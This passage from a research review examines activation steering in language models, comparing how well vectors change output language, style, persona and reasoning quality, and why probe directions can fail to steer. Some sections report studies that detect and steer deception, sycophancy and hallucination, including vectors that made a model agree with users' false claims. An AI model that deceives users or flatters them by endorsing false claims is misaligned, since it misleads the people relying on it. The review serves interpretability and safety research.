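No real system could stop this way, because it would need to know the correct answer in advance. The method also credits the model for lucky guesses. A model that switches among GPQA's four options over 125 steps will probably choose the right one at some point, whether or not it has solved the problem. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In separate tests on questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found harmful overthinking in 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice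 ones, whereas lucky guesses would produce a higher rate on multiple-choice questions.

Simply stopping earlier did not solve the problem. On the image questions, the researchers stopped the model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. An answer can stay the same for several steps and still be wrong, and stopping early then prevents the model from correcting it.

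Steering models towards longer reasoning also lowered their accuracy in some tests. When Sheng and colleagues did this to QwQ on GPQA, it wrote about 1,800 more tokens and its accuracy fell by 4.7 points. On a task of predicting a program's output, the smallest distilled model's accuracy was 26.3% when steering held its reasoning to about 2,000 tokens, 8.7% without steering at about 4,700, and 0.8% when steering extended it to about 10,500. Sheng and colleagues found that in long responses this model tended to stop following its instructions or run out of space before answering.

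## Comparison with concrete features

Abstractness is a poor predictor of how hard a property is to steer. Several researchers have used the same procedure to steer a model towards many different properties, and some of the most concrete targets are among the hardest. This counts against one explanation for the mixed results so far, which is that reasoning quality is too abstract to steer. On that explanation, adding a vector should work better for concrete properties, such as the language of a text, than for abstract ones.

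### Output language

Some concrete features steer very well. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested output language in two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. To find a direction for English and Chinese, Srivastav ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents through each model. At each layer, Srivastav used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, then kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering strength α is scaled so that α = 1 moves the average English activation to the position of the average Chinese one along this direction. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output when Srivastav steered at layer 18 of 24, with α = 5 for the English prompts.

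| | No steering | Language direction | Random direction, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, steered towards Chinese | 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese prompts, steered towards English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the result depends on the language direction itself. Weaker steering also worked, with α = 3 at layer 17 producing 94.9% Chinese characters and little repetition. The method also switched both models between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so it does not depend on a change of script.

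Steering worked better at some layers than at others. Qwen was hard to switch from English to Chinese at layer 12. Steering at the last layer changed the language easily in both models, but the text often collapsed into repetition. Random directions also caused some drift between languages in Llama's late layers, so part of the effect there is not specific to the language direction.

Srivastav also removed each activation's component along the direction. Doing this in Qwen's last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Removing the component from early or middle layers had no such effect, and Spanish output often persisted after the removal. The model therefore probably represents language along more than one direction, even though adding one of them is enough to change the output language.

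It is less clear that steering changes only the language. Srivastav argues that steering preserves meaning, and in one example a Spanish refusal of a harmful request became an English refusal. But in another, the unsteered model correctly wrote in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. When Srivastav steered it towards English at layer 18, it wrote that Dylan had never won the prize. A model this small might make the same mistake in English without steering, and comparing the steered text with an unsteered English answer would help to check this.

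### 150 concepts under one procedure

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts. They divided the concepts equally among three levels:

- Low-level concepts concern form, such as writing in capitals, writing in Chinese or using exactly three bullet points.
- Mid-level concepts concern the way a response makes its points, such as hedging, expressing doubt or including a brief self-check.
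- High-level concepts concern persona, topic and overall framing, such as writing as a lawyer or mentioning physics.

The researchers used the same 50 prompts for every concept. They tested 45 strengths for mean-difference vectors and 18 for probe weights, which produced 1.4 million responses. A language model counted a response as a success if it showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently. The table gives success rates in percent.

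| | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mean difference | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe weights | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mean difference | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, probe weights | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mean difference | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe weights | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

All the rates are low, mainly because each one pools every strength. Many strengths are too weak to produce the concept, and many others make the response incoherent. If a concept worked at 9 of the 45 strengths for every prompt, its rate would be 20%, even though choosing the right strength would work every time. Fan and colleagues also left out cases where the response already showed the concept without steering, which removed some of the easiest combinations.

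Low-level concepts had the lowest rate in all six rows, about half the rate of the other two levels. Fan and colleagues conclude that linear vectors capture surface features less well than they capture more abstract concepts. However, a pooled rate depends partly on how wide the range of working strengths is, so a low-level concept could steer perfectly within a narrow range and still have a low rate.

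The low-level targets are also stricter. Many kinds of phrasing count as assertive, but a response with four bullet points fails the test for exactly three. Fan and colleagues included that target even though it seemed impossible to steer. The vector pushes the model the same way at every token, but the model has to write three bullet points and then stop. Writing in Chinese does not require the model to change its behavior partway through, and Srivastav achieved it almost every time in a model of similar size. The low average is therefore weak evidence about concrete features that a model can apply throughout a text.

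Several mid-level concepts resemble reasoning-quality properties. For example, hedging is a visible sign of low confidence, and self-checking of deliberation. But Fan and colleagues judged success only by whether the text had the requested appearance. They did not test whether the hedging was justified or whether the check could have found an error.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens' activations whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts left out of training, its macro-F1 (an average score over the three outcomes) was about 0.7 for mean-difference vectors. A classifier that used only the vector's length and strength scored 0.52 to 0.64. Success therefore depends partly on how a vector changes the activations, and this relationship carries over from one concept to another.

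### Personalities, public figures and writing styles

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the responses showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Steering | Prompting |
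|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. They argue that a vector can make the model more extraverted but can't supply the facts needed to speak as Marie Curie. The model does have many of those facts, since it uses them when a prompt names her. The vector may lack them because it is an average over many answers. Curie would mention different facts in response to different questions, so averaging would keep her general manner but lose most of the facts. Averaging the question-specific directions for reasoning tasks similarly removed most of their benefit.

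The exact ranking of the categories is uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and style cues peaked highest, but personality traits have the best score in the table. The only finding common to both analyses is that steering worked worst for public figures.

Steered responses were also less relevant and less coherent than prompted ones. Averaged over all trials, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A response can therefore score high for extraversion without answering the question. Bas and Novak tested only one layer, and steering at another might work better for public figures or formatting.

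Even among writing styles, some are much easier to steer than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, choosing the layer and strength separately for each trait. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure were among the ten best in both models. Rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay format were among the ten worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme is less common and matters mostly at the ends of lines.

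Many vectors worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them. The vector for second-person writing transferred poorly in both models, while the one for tweet style became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues used a different judge and rating scale for the new tasks, so the size of the changes is uncertain. But the results show that how well a vector works may depend on the task, even for something as simple as a writing style.

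Studies disagree about whether the training activations can predict which vectors will work. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between the distance from positive to negative examples and the strength of the steered behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation predict steerability in several families of models. The studies may be measuring different things, because distance alone ignores how much each group varies. Two groups whose averages are 10 units apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 20, but groups 2 units apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 0.5. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports success with another predictor, which measures how directly a concept's activations favour particular output words.

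### From a general aim to an exact word

Comparisons between concepts are difficult because a personality and a punctuation mark differ in much more than abstractness. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, reduced this problem by specifying the same general aim at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the levels are:

1. Express high enthusiasm.
2. Express it through celebratory emphasis.
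3. Include the word "hooray".

Their main benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three domains: language features, personality and sentiment. An additional domain covers reasoning patterns. GPT-4.1 mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on the target concept, instruction following and fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any rating is low. The table gives this score for mean-difference vectors, averaged over the three main domains.

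| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, main domains | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning patterns | 2.04 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main domains | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning patterns | 1.93 | 1.73 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, main domains | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning patterns | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.16 |

Steering worked about equally well at the first two levels of the main domains and almost completely failed at the third, where the target is most concrete. One reason may be that a single word contributes little to an average over a whole answer. Vectors trained directly on the example pairs scored between 1.6 and 2.1 at the third level of Gemma's main domains, so the failure is not a general limit on fixed vectors.

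This study comes closest to directly comparing reasoning with style because it includes a reasoning domain. At the first two levels, mean-difference vectors did worse on reasoning patterns than on the main domains in all three models. The models could produce the requested text, since a prompt with three examples scored between 3.2 and 3.7 on reasoning patterns at every level. Trained vectors also did worse on reasoning patterns at the first level. Vectors from principal component analysis showed no consistent gap, but they worked less well overall.

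However, the test measures how a response describes or displays reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning is good. In one example, which targets deductive reasoning, the model is asked how it decides whether a move in a board game is allowed. The matching answer is that it deduces this strictly from the stated rules, and the contrasting answer is that it relies on intuition. Neither answer applies the rules to an actual move. A vector could therefore score well by making the model claim to reason deductively, even if the model made just as many errors.

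### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Properties that depend on more than wording can be easy to detect and hard to steer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, only in Llama 3.1 8B. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, and call its label "relational, not lexical" because a probe has to combine the reply with the truth of the claim. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe on each dataset.

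| | Held-out examples of the same kind | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 on one dataset, 0.706 on another |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The two deception results differ because the easier dataset resembles the training data. In both the easier dataset and the training data, the deceptive and honest examples have identical answers, and only the instructions or circumstances make one of them deceptive. In the harder dataset, the answers differ. The sycophancy test data was also close to its training data, using the same template with arithmetic in place of general facts.

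Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways. In the first, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers yes or no to whether the behaviour is present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect of steering is

effect = (D₋* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D₋ and D₊ are the averages for transcripts without and with the behaviour, and D₋* is the average for steered transcripts without it. An effect of 1 closes the whole gap. In the second measure, the steered model writes its own reply, and another language model rates the behaviour from 1 to 10.

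The two measures often disagreed on new data. For high stakes, the strongest mean-difference steering had an effect of 1.34 on the yes-or-no answers, more than the full gap, but raised the rating of the model's own replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. For the harder deception data, the effect was 0.35, and the ratings moved by at most 1.3 points from 6.7. The vectors therefore changed how the model classified a transcript much more than how it behaved. For high stakes, this is partly expected because a reply can do little to change how serious the user's situation is.

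Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern. At a moderate strength, the mean-difference vector raised the sycophancy rating for replies to new arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42, although coherence fell to 4.17 out of 10. The effect on the yes-or-no answers was −0.92, so the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. But the users in the test prompts made false claims, so any vector that made the model agree with them would have raised the sycophancy rating. The researchers also did not check whether their probes distinguish sycophantic from honest agreement, so the vector may represent agreement in general.

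### Adding a style and satisfying a relation

These results show that abstractness alone cannot explain why steering fails. Steering works far better for personality than for the word "hooray", even though personality is more abstract. A more plausible explanation is that a style can be added to almost any text, whereas correctness and faithfulness depend on how the text relates to something outside it. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

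We can translate "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of France is Paris" into Spanish, or make both sound more tentative, without knowing whether either is true. To make both correct, we have to change Sydney to Canberra and leave Paris alone. Adding a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount for both, so it can correct the first sentence without spoiling the second only if the model's later computation responds differently to that change in the two sentences.

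Nwadike and colleagues studied a number puzzle in which reachability, a relation of this kind, was decodable but not usefully steerable. Some concrete features also depend on relations, but within the text. Whether a line rhymes depends on an earlier line, and whether a bullet point should be the last depends on how many came before it. The poor results for rhyme and the doubts about exact counts fit the explanation, although strict marking could also account for them.

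Two steering results are apparent counterexamples. Bas and Novak's steering increased hallucination, which depends on how a statement relates to the world, by more than 60 points over prompting. Steering also increased honesty in the work of Herbster and colleagues. A general change of manner could produce both results. A model can invent details in answer to any question without finding the particular facts that a correct answer requires, and it may become more honest just by concealing less. A fixed vector can therefore change a relational property when one manner suits every case in the test, but the effect may not carry over to cases that require different responses.

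The distinction also applies among reasoning-quality properties. A model can write a longer chain of thought, backtrack more often or sound less certain on almost any problem, and researchers have steered all three behaviours. Whether the backtracking was necessary or the doubt was justified depends on the problem. A vector for "deliberation" or "confidence" may therefore control style well without improving the model's judgement about when to deliberate or how confident to be.

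No study here compares a style with a property such as correctness or faithfulness under matched conditions. A good test would also separate abstractness from dependence on a relation, which requires four targets: a concrete style, such as writing in Spanish; an abstract style, such as warmth; a concrete relation, such as ending with the same word as the question, which a program can check exactly; and an abstract relation, such as the correctness of a proof. All four would need the same model, number of examples, search over layers and strengths, and random vectors of equal length. Warmth should be harder to steer than the repeated word if abstractness makes steering difficult, but easier if the difficulty comes from dependence on a relation.

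## Why the direction that detects a property may not change it

Even when a fixed vector could change a property, researchers may add the wrong one. Many studies reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector. But a good probe uses anything that helps separate two groups of activations, including coordinates unrelated to the property. Adding the probe's weights to an activation changes those coordinates too.

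### A detector that cancels noise

Let Δμ be the mean difference between positive and negative examples. Examples within each class also vary for other reasons, such as topic and length. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how closely the coordinates vary together. A probe with weights w works well if the gap between the two average scores is large compared with the spread of scores within each class, so the best w maximises

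(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The solution is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where ∝ means that the two sides point the same way. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same Σ, no other detector has a higher AUROC. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which examples vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the class means differ only in the first, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The first coordinate alone separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.76. The best detector is proportional to (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate leaves the gap between the class means at 1 but cuts the standard deviation of the scores within each class from 1 to 0.44, which raises the AUROC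 to 0.95.

The second coordinate helps detect the property only because it measures how much of the first is noise. Subtracting that noise makes the property easier to detect, but changing the second coordinate inside the model doesn't change the property.

Steering along the detector changes both coordinates. Raising the first coordinate of an average negative example to the positive average means adding (1, −0.9), which also lowers the second coordinate by 0.9. Among positive examples with the same first coordinate, the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the steered activation ends up about two standard deviations from that average. Adding the mean difference instead moves the average negative example exactly to the positive average.

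Which direction steers better still depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they respond only to the first coordinate, the mean difference is the better choice. If they compute something like the detector's score, the detector's direction is more efficient, because a step of length 1 along it raises that score by 1.35, compared with 1 for a step of the same length along the mean difference.

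Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a way to steer with a probe without adding its weights to the activation. Their method applies to the final activation h, from which the model computes the probability p of each possible next token. Each token has an output vector γ, and h corresponds to the average

φ(h) = p₁γ₁ + p₂γ₂ + … + pₙγₙ

Dual steering adds the probe's weights to φ(h) and then finds the activation that corresponds to the result. Park and colleagues prove that, among all final activations with the same probe score, this one changes the output probabilities least. In one example, they used a probe for third-person verbs on a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely.

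The proof assumes that the probe is correct, and it covers only activations that directly determine output probabilities. Most attempts to steer reasoning change a middle layer, where many steps separate the activation from the output. At those layers, researchers have to find by experiment which direction works.

### Between the detector and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the detector and the mean difference:

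w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the detector, and a large λ gives one close to the mean difference. λ is expressed as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

They used the same three models as in their abstention experiment. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured how much steering favoured positive words over negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". They again compared directions when their side effects on unrelated text were equal, so that no direction could appear to steer better just because it disturbed the model more.

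In all six combinations of model and property, detection was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with only 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The probes and steering experiments used different texts in the original tests and the same format in the matched tests.

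| | Truthfulness, original | Truthfulness, matched | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The detector was usually the weaker steering vector, but in Gemma's matched truthfulness test it beat the mean difference, partly because the mean difference's effect had fallen by about two thirds. The 0.22 for Llama also understates how well the best detector steered, because detection in that test was best at 32τ.

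The mean difference wasn't always the best steering vector either. In the original sentiment tests, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect on held-out examples, though with matched texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. More reliably, detection and steering worked best at different points in the range. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detection directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was an early layer in Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 results come from only three models and two properties, so they are not independent.

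The geometry of the two-coordinate example explains much of this pattern. If only the part of a push along the mean difference matters, a direction's effect should be proportional to its cosine similarity with the mean difference, multiplied by the largest push possible along it within the side-effect limit. Directions near the detector had similarities of only 0.25–0.46 and allowed pushes only 1.3–1.5 times as large. Predictions from these two quantities correlated at 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects across the range, although they were too low in Gemma.

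In Gemma, too, directions that detected a property poorly could still steer the model. The mean-difference directions had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering with them changed the model's behaviour on both. A researcher who discarded vectors with a low AUROC would have missed these directions.

A probe may still include some information that the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) compared a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features most aligned with the probe and those that most influenced the output overlapped by only about 12%, so the probe's weights alone did not show which features influenced the output most. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features.

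### Moving a direction to another model

Probes and steering vectors also need different treatment when researchers transfer them between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, and another map N from B's to A's. A steering vector v is a step between activations, so it becomes Mv in model B. A probe with weights w has to score B's activations after N converts them into A's, so its new weights are Nᵀw.

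Transferring a good vector between models with the wrong rule can make it look useless. When the researchers transferred Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness to other models as a steering vector, it had 62–69% of the effect of those models' own vectors. When they transferred it as if it were a probe, it had no useful effect.

With the correct rules, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this share was smaller than the probes' share. Part of this gap arises because AUROC can't exceed 1, which makes large differences between very good probes look small. On a scale without this ceiling, probes transferred better than mean differences in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may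 have weakened the steering vectors. These results therefore don't yet establish that models are more alike in how a property can be detected than in how it can be changed.

### A failed steering test that a better vector rescued

A poor choice of direction can make a steerable behaviour look unsteerable. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between the system prompt and the user's instructions, such as when the system prompt specifies JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

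The researchers built probes from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The covariance-adjusted probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, counting both outcomes equally. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, reached 92%, and the mean difference reached 81%. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%. The three probe directions had average cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.30, so probes can perform well while pointing in very different directions.

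For steering, the researchers used four conflicts between instructions and put each instruction in the system prompt in turn. The table shows the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Detector with the best separation | 0.156 |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
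| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

Each probe probably contains details of its own conflict, such as the difference between JSON and prose. Averaging the four would weaken these details and preserve what the probes have in common. A single probe fitted on all four conflicts steered the model less well than the average, even though the two pointed in similar directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts with the largest activation differences, which dominated the single probe.

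The share rose above 0.65 in six of the eight versions of the conflicts but stayed near zero in the other two. The steering tests used only one model and the same four conflicts that supplied the probes, and they did not include the plain mean difference, so they don't show that averaging probes is better than the usual method. They do show that failing to steer a behaviour with the best detector is weak evidence that the behaviour can't be steered.

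A better vector may not fix every failure. In the ChainSearch puzzle, even vectors that Nwadike and colleagues optimised directly for correct answers produced no reliable gain.

### Why one vector affects inputs differently

Steering can have a positive effect on average and still fail on individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested mean-difference vectors on 40 datasets in two chat models, using questions with two possible answers. For several behaviours, steering pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions.

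The format of the question explained some of this variation. A vector might work better when the target answer was labelled A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No", and the favoured label differed between behaviours. Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the examples they used to build the vectors, so balanced examples alone don't prevent the problem. Some behaviours barely responded to steering, and the same ones tended to be hard to steer in both models.

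Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the activations for causes of unreliable steering. Across 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. For example, three pairs might differ by 3, 2 and 1 along some direction, and three others by 8, −1 and −1. Both sets average 2, but only in the first do all the differences point the same way.

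Braun and colleagues also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the mean difference. They compared behaviours within one model, so their finding doesn't give a minimum separation that applies to every model. It therefore need not conflict with the result for Gemma, where the mean difference steered the model despite a low AUROC.

*Signatures of Steerability* combines the gap and the spread in one measure:

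signal-to-noise ratio = |Δμ|² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also describes a simulation in which the property's true direction was known. In that simulation, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction.

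*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that a single linear shift is often too simple to match how models represent behaviours. But the simulation assumed a linear direction throughout, and the mean difference still sometimes recovered that direction poorly. A low ratio could therefore mean either that the property has no single direction or that the examples isolate the property poorly.

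More examples of the same kind would probably not help isolate a property. Braun and colleagues found that with 200 or more examples, repeated estimates of the same vector had cosine similarities above 0.99. But vectors built from different kinds of prompt had similarities as low as 0.07, which suggests that each kind adds its own consistent differences to the vector. Researchers may need to vary the prompts more. Averaging probes from different conflicts was one way to do this.

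Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some variation between inputs is unavoidable. For each input, the axis of the cylinder is the direction from the current activation to one that produces a fluent response with the desired concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will have one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part brings in other concepts and, depending on its direction, either helps the target concept appear or suppresses it.

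They argue that the helpful directions are unpredictable because models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional activation might represent three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The step (1, 1) could then be one unit of each of the first two concepts or 1.41 units of the third. The step alone doesn't determine which concepts it contains, so it can't be used to predict which sideways changes will help.

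Gao and colleagues tested the account on 100 concepts in two models. When they reduced the sideways part of a vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The same vector did not have similar effects on inputs with similar steps (r = −0.034).

These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that responses are unpredictable in general. The theorem covers only predictions made from the step and the steering vector, and the full activation contains more information. For instance, Fan and colleagues' classifier predicted the outcome of steering fairly well from the activations for the first few tokens. Finding the axis requires a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept, so the account is more useful for explaining failures than for avoiding them.

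A probe's confidence may not predict which inputs steering will help. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical language models, reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence in individual cases and the effect of steering.

### Layer, strength and broken text

Steering can also fail because researchers choose the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a vector meant to change answers from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but worked at a later one. To explain this, the paper applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. For sequences such as the days of the week, this step never produced the right answer before layer 18 of 26, although a small trained network could recover 91% of the answers at layer 5.

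The experiment shows that a null result at the middle layer is weak evidence about the other layers. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the early layers encode these answers nonlinearly and that an ordinary steering vector therefore can't change them. The output step is only one possible linear readout, and another might have worked.

Vectors don't always have a larger effect at later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vector had its largest effect at layer 10 of 32. At layer 28, its effect was only about 2% as large, even though they allowed larger side effects there and the best AUROC barely fell, from 0.95 to 0.94. Their sentiment vector was most effective at layer 28.

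One likely reason is that the sentiment and Paris tests depend on the next word, which a change in a late layer can directly make more likely. The truthfulness test scores whole answers, and choosing between them may depend on computation in earlier layers. Reasoning quality also has no single word to promote, so the best layer for changing it may be closer to the one for truthfulness. A researcher can't find that layer by looking for the highest AUROC.

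The right strength also differs between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, a push of 10% of the activation's length suited Llama and Qwen, but its side effect was about 100 times as large in Gemma, so they used 1% for that model. In the instruction-conflict study, the averaged probe worked best at a strength of 7, and by 10 the model was repeating itself severely. Testing only very low or very high strengths would have missed the effect.

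Choosing the steering strength automatically doesn't remove the problem. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusts the strength at each layer until a probe's probability is close to 0 or 1. This controlled the probe's score almost perfectly, but adding a probe's weights to the model's activations always moves that score. The researchers used a separate language model to judge whether the text had changed as intended. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, but some cases needed up to 249.

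*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the largest strength that does not make the output degenerate. Researchers can then search below that limit for the strength at which the output best expresses the concept without losing too much quality.

The limit may exist because strong steering creates activations unlike any the model normally produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that normal activations lie near a curved surface, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from it. If so, steering with a detector could damage the text at a lower strength than steering with the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the detector moved the activation into an unusual region, while the mean difference moved it to the average of the positive class.

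Incoherent text can make steering look better or worse than it is. One setting in the instruction-conflict study seemed to raise compliance with the system prompt to 0.276, but 98.3% of the responses were repetitive loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only coherent responses in their main results. This prevents loops from counting as successes, but it can overstate the benefit of a vector that makes many responses incoherent and improves the few that remain.

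On reasoning tasks, incoherent responses usually count as wrong answers, so they can hide an improvement. Suppose that, out of 100 solutions, steering corrects 10 but turns 15 correct ones into gibberish. Accuracy falls by 5 points, and a researcher looking only at accuracy would conclude that the vector doesn't improve reasoning. Weaker steering might have kept most of the corrections and avoided most of the damage.

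## Does failed steering show that the representation is missing?

After three kinds of vector failed to improve reasoning in ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues questioned whether the linear representation hypothesis is enough to find useful directions for reasoning. It is tempting to go further and conclude that a model has no linear representation of a property if nobody can steer it. That conclusion needs an argument like this:

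1. If a model represents a property linearly, adding the property's direction changes the model's behaviour.
2. The researchers' methods would have found that direction.
3. The researchers measured the behaviour that should have changed.
4. Steering failed, so the model does not represent the property linearly.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

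### A flag that the solver never reads

Premise 1 has some mathematical support. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that, under a suitable choice of geometry, connects three versions of the hypothesis: that example pairs for a concept differ along a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. But the proof covers only the last layer, where the model converts the activation directly into token probabilities. In an earlier layer, a direction affects the output only if later computation uses it.

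A thought experiment shows how a perfect representation could fail the steering test. Suppose a model is solving an equation and its activation has two parts. The first part, s, holds the working. The second, f, is a flag that equals +1 if the working is correct and −1 if it contains an error. The later layers compute

answer = A(s)

stated confidence = C(f)

A linear probe can read the flag f with an AUROC of 1. Changing f from −1 to +1 makes the model express more confidence, but the wrong answer stays the same because A does not depend on f. A researcher who measured only accuracy would find that steering along the best possible direction for correctness had no effect.

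Giving the solver access to the flag might not help either. Suppose the model goes back a step whenever f is −1. Pushing a faulty solution towards "correct" would stop the model from going back, so accuracy could fall. Pushing it towards "incorrect" would make the model go back, but the model would still have to choose a better step. The better step might be dividing by 3 in one equation and adding 7 in another, and a fixed vector carries no information about which equation the model is solving.

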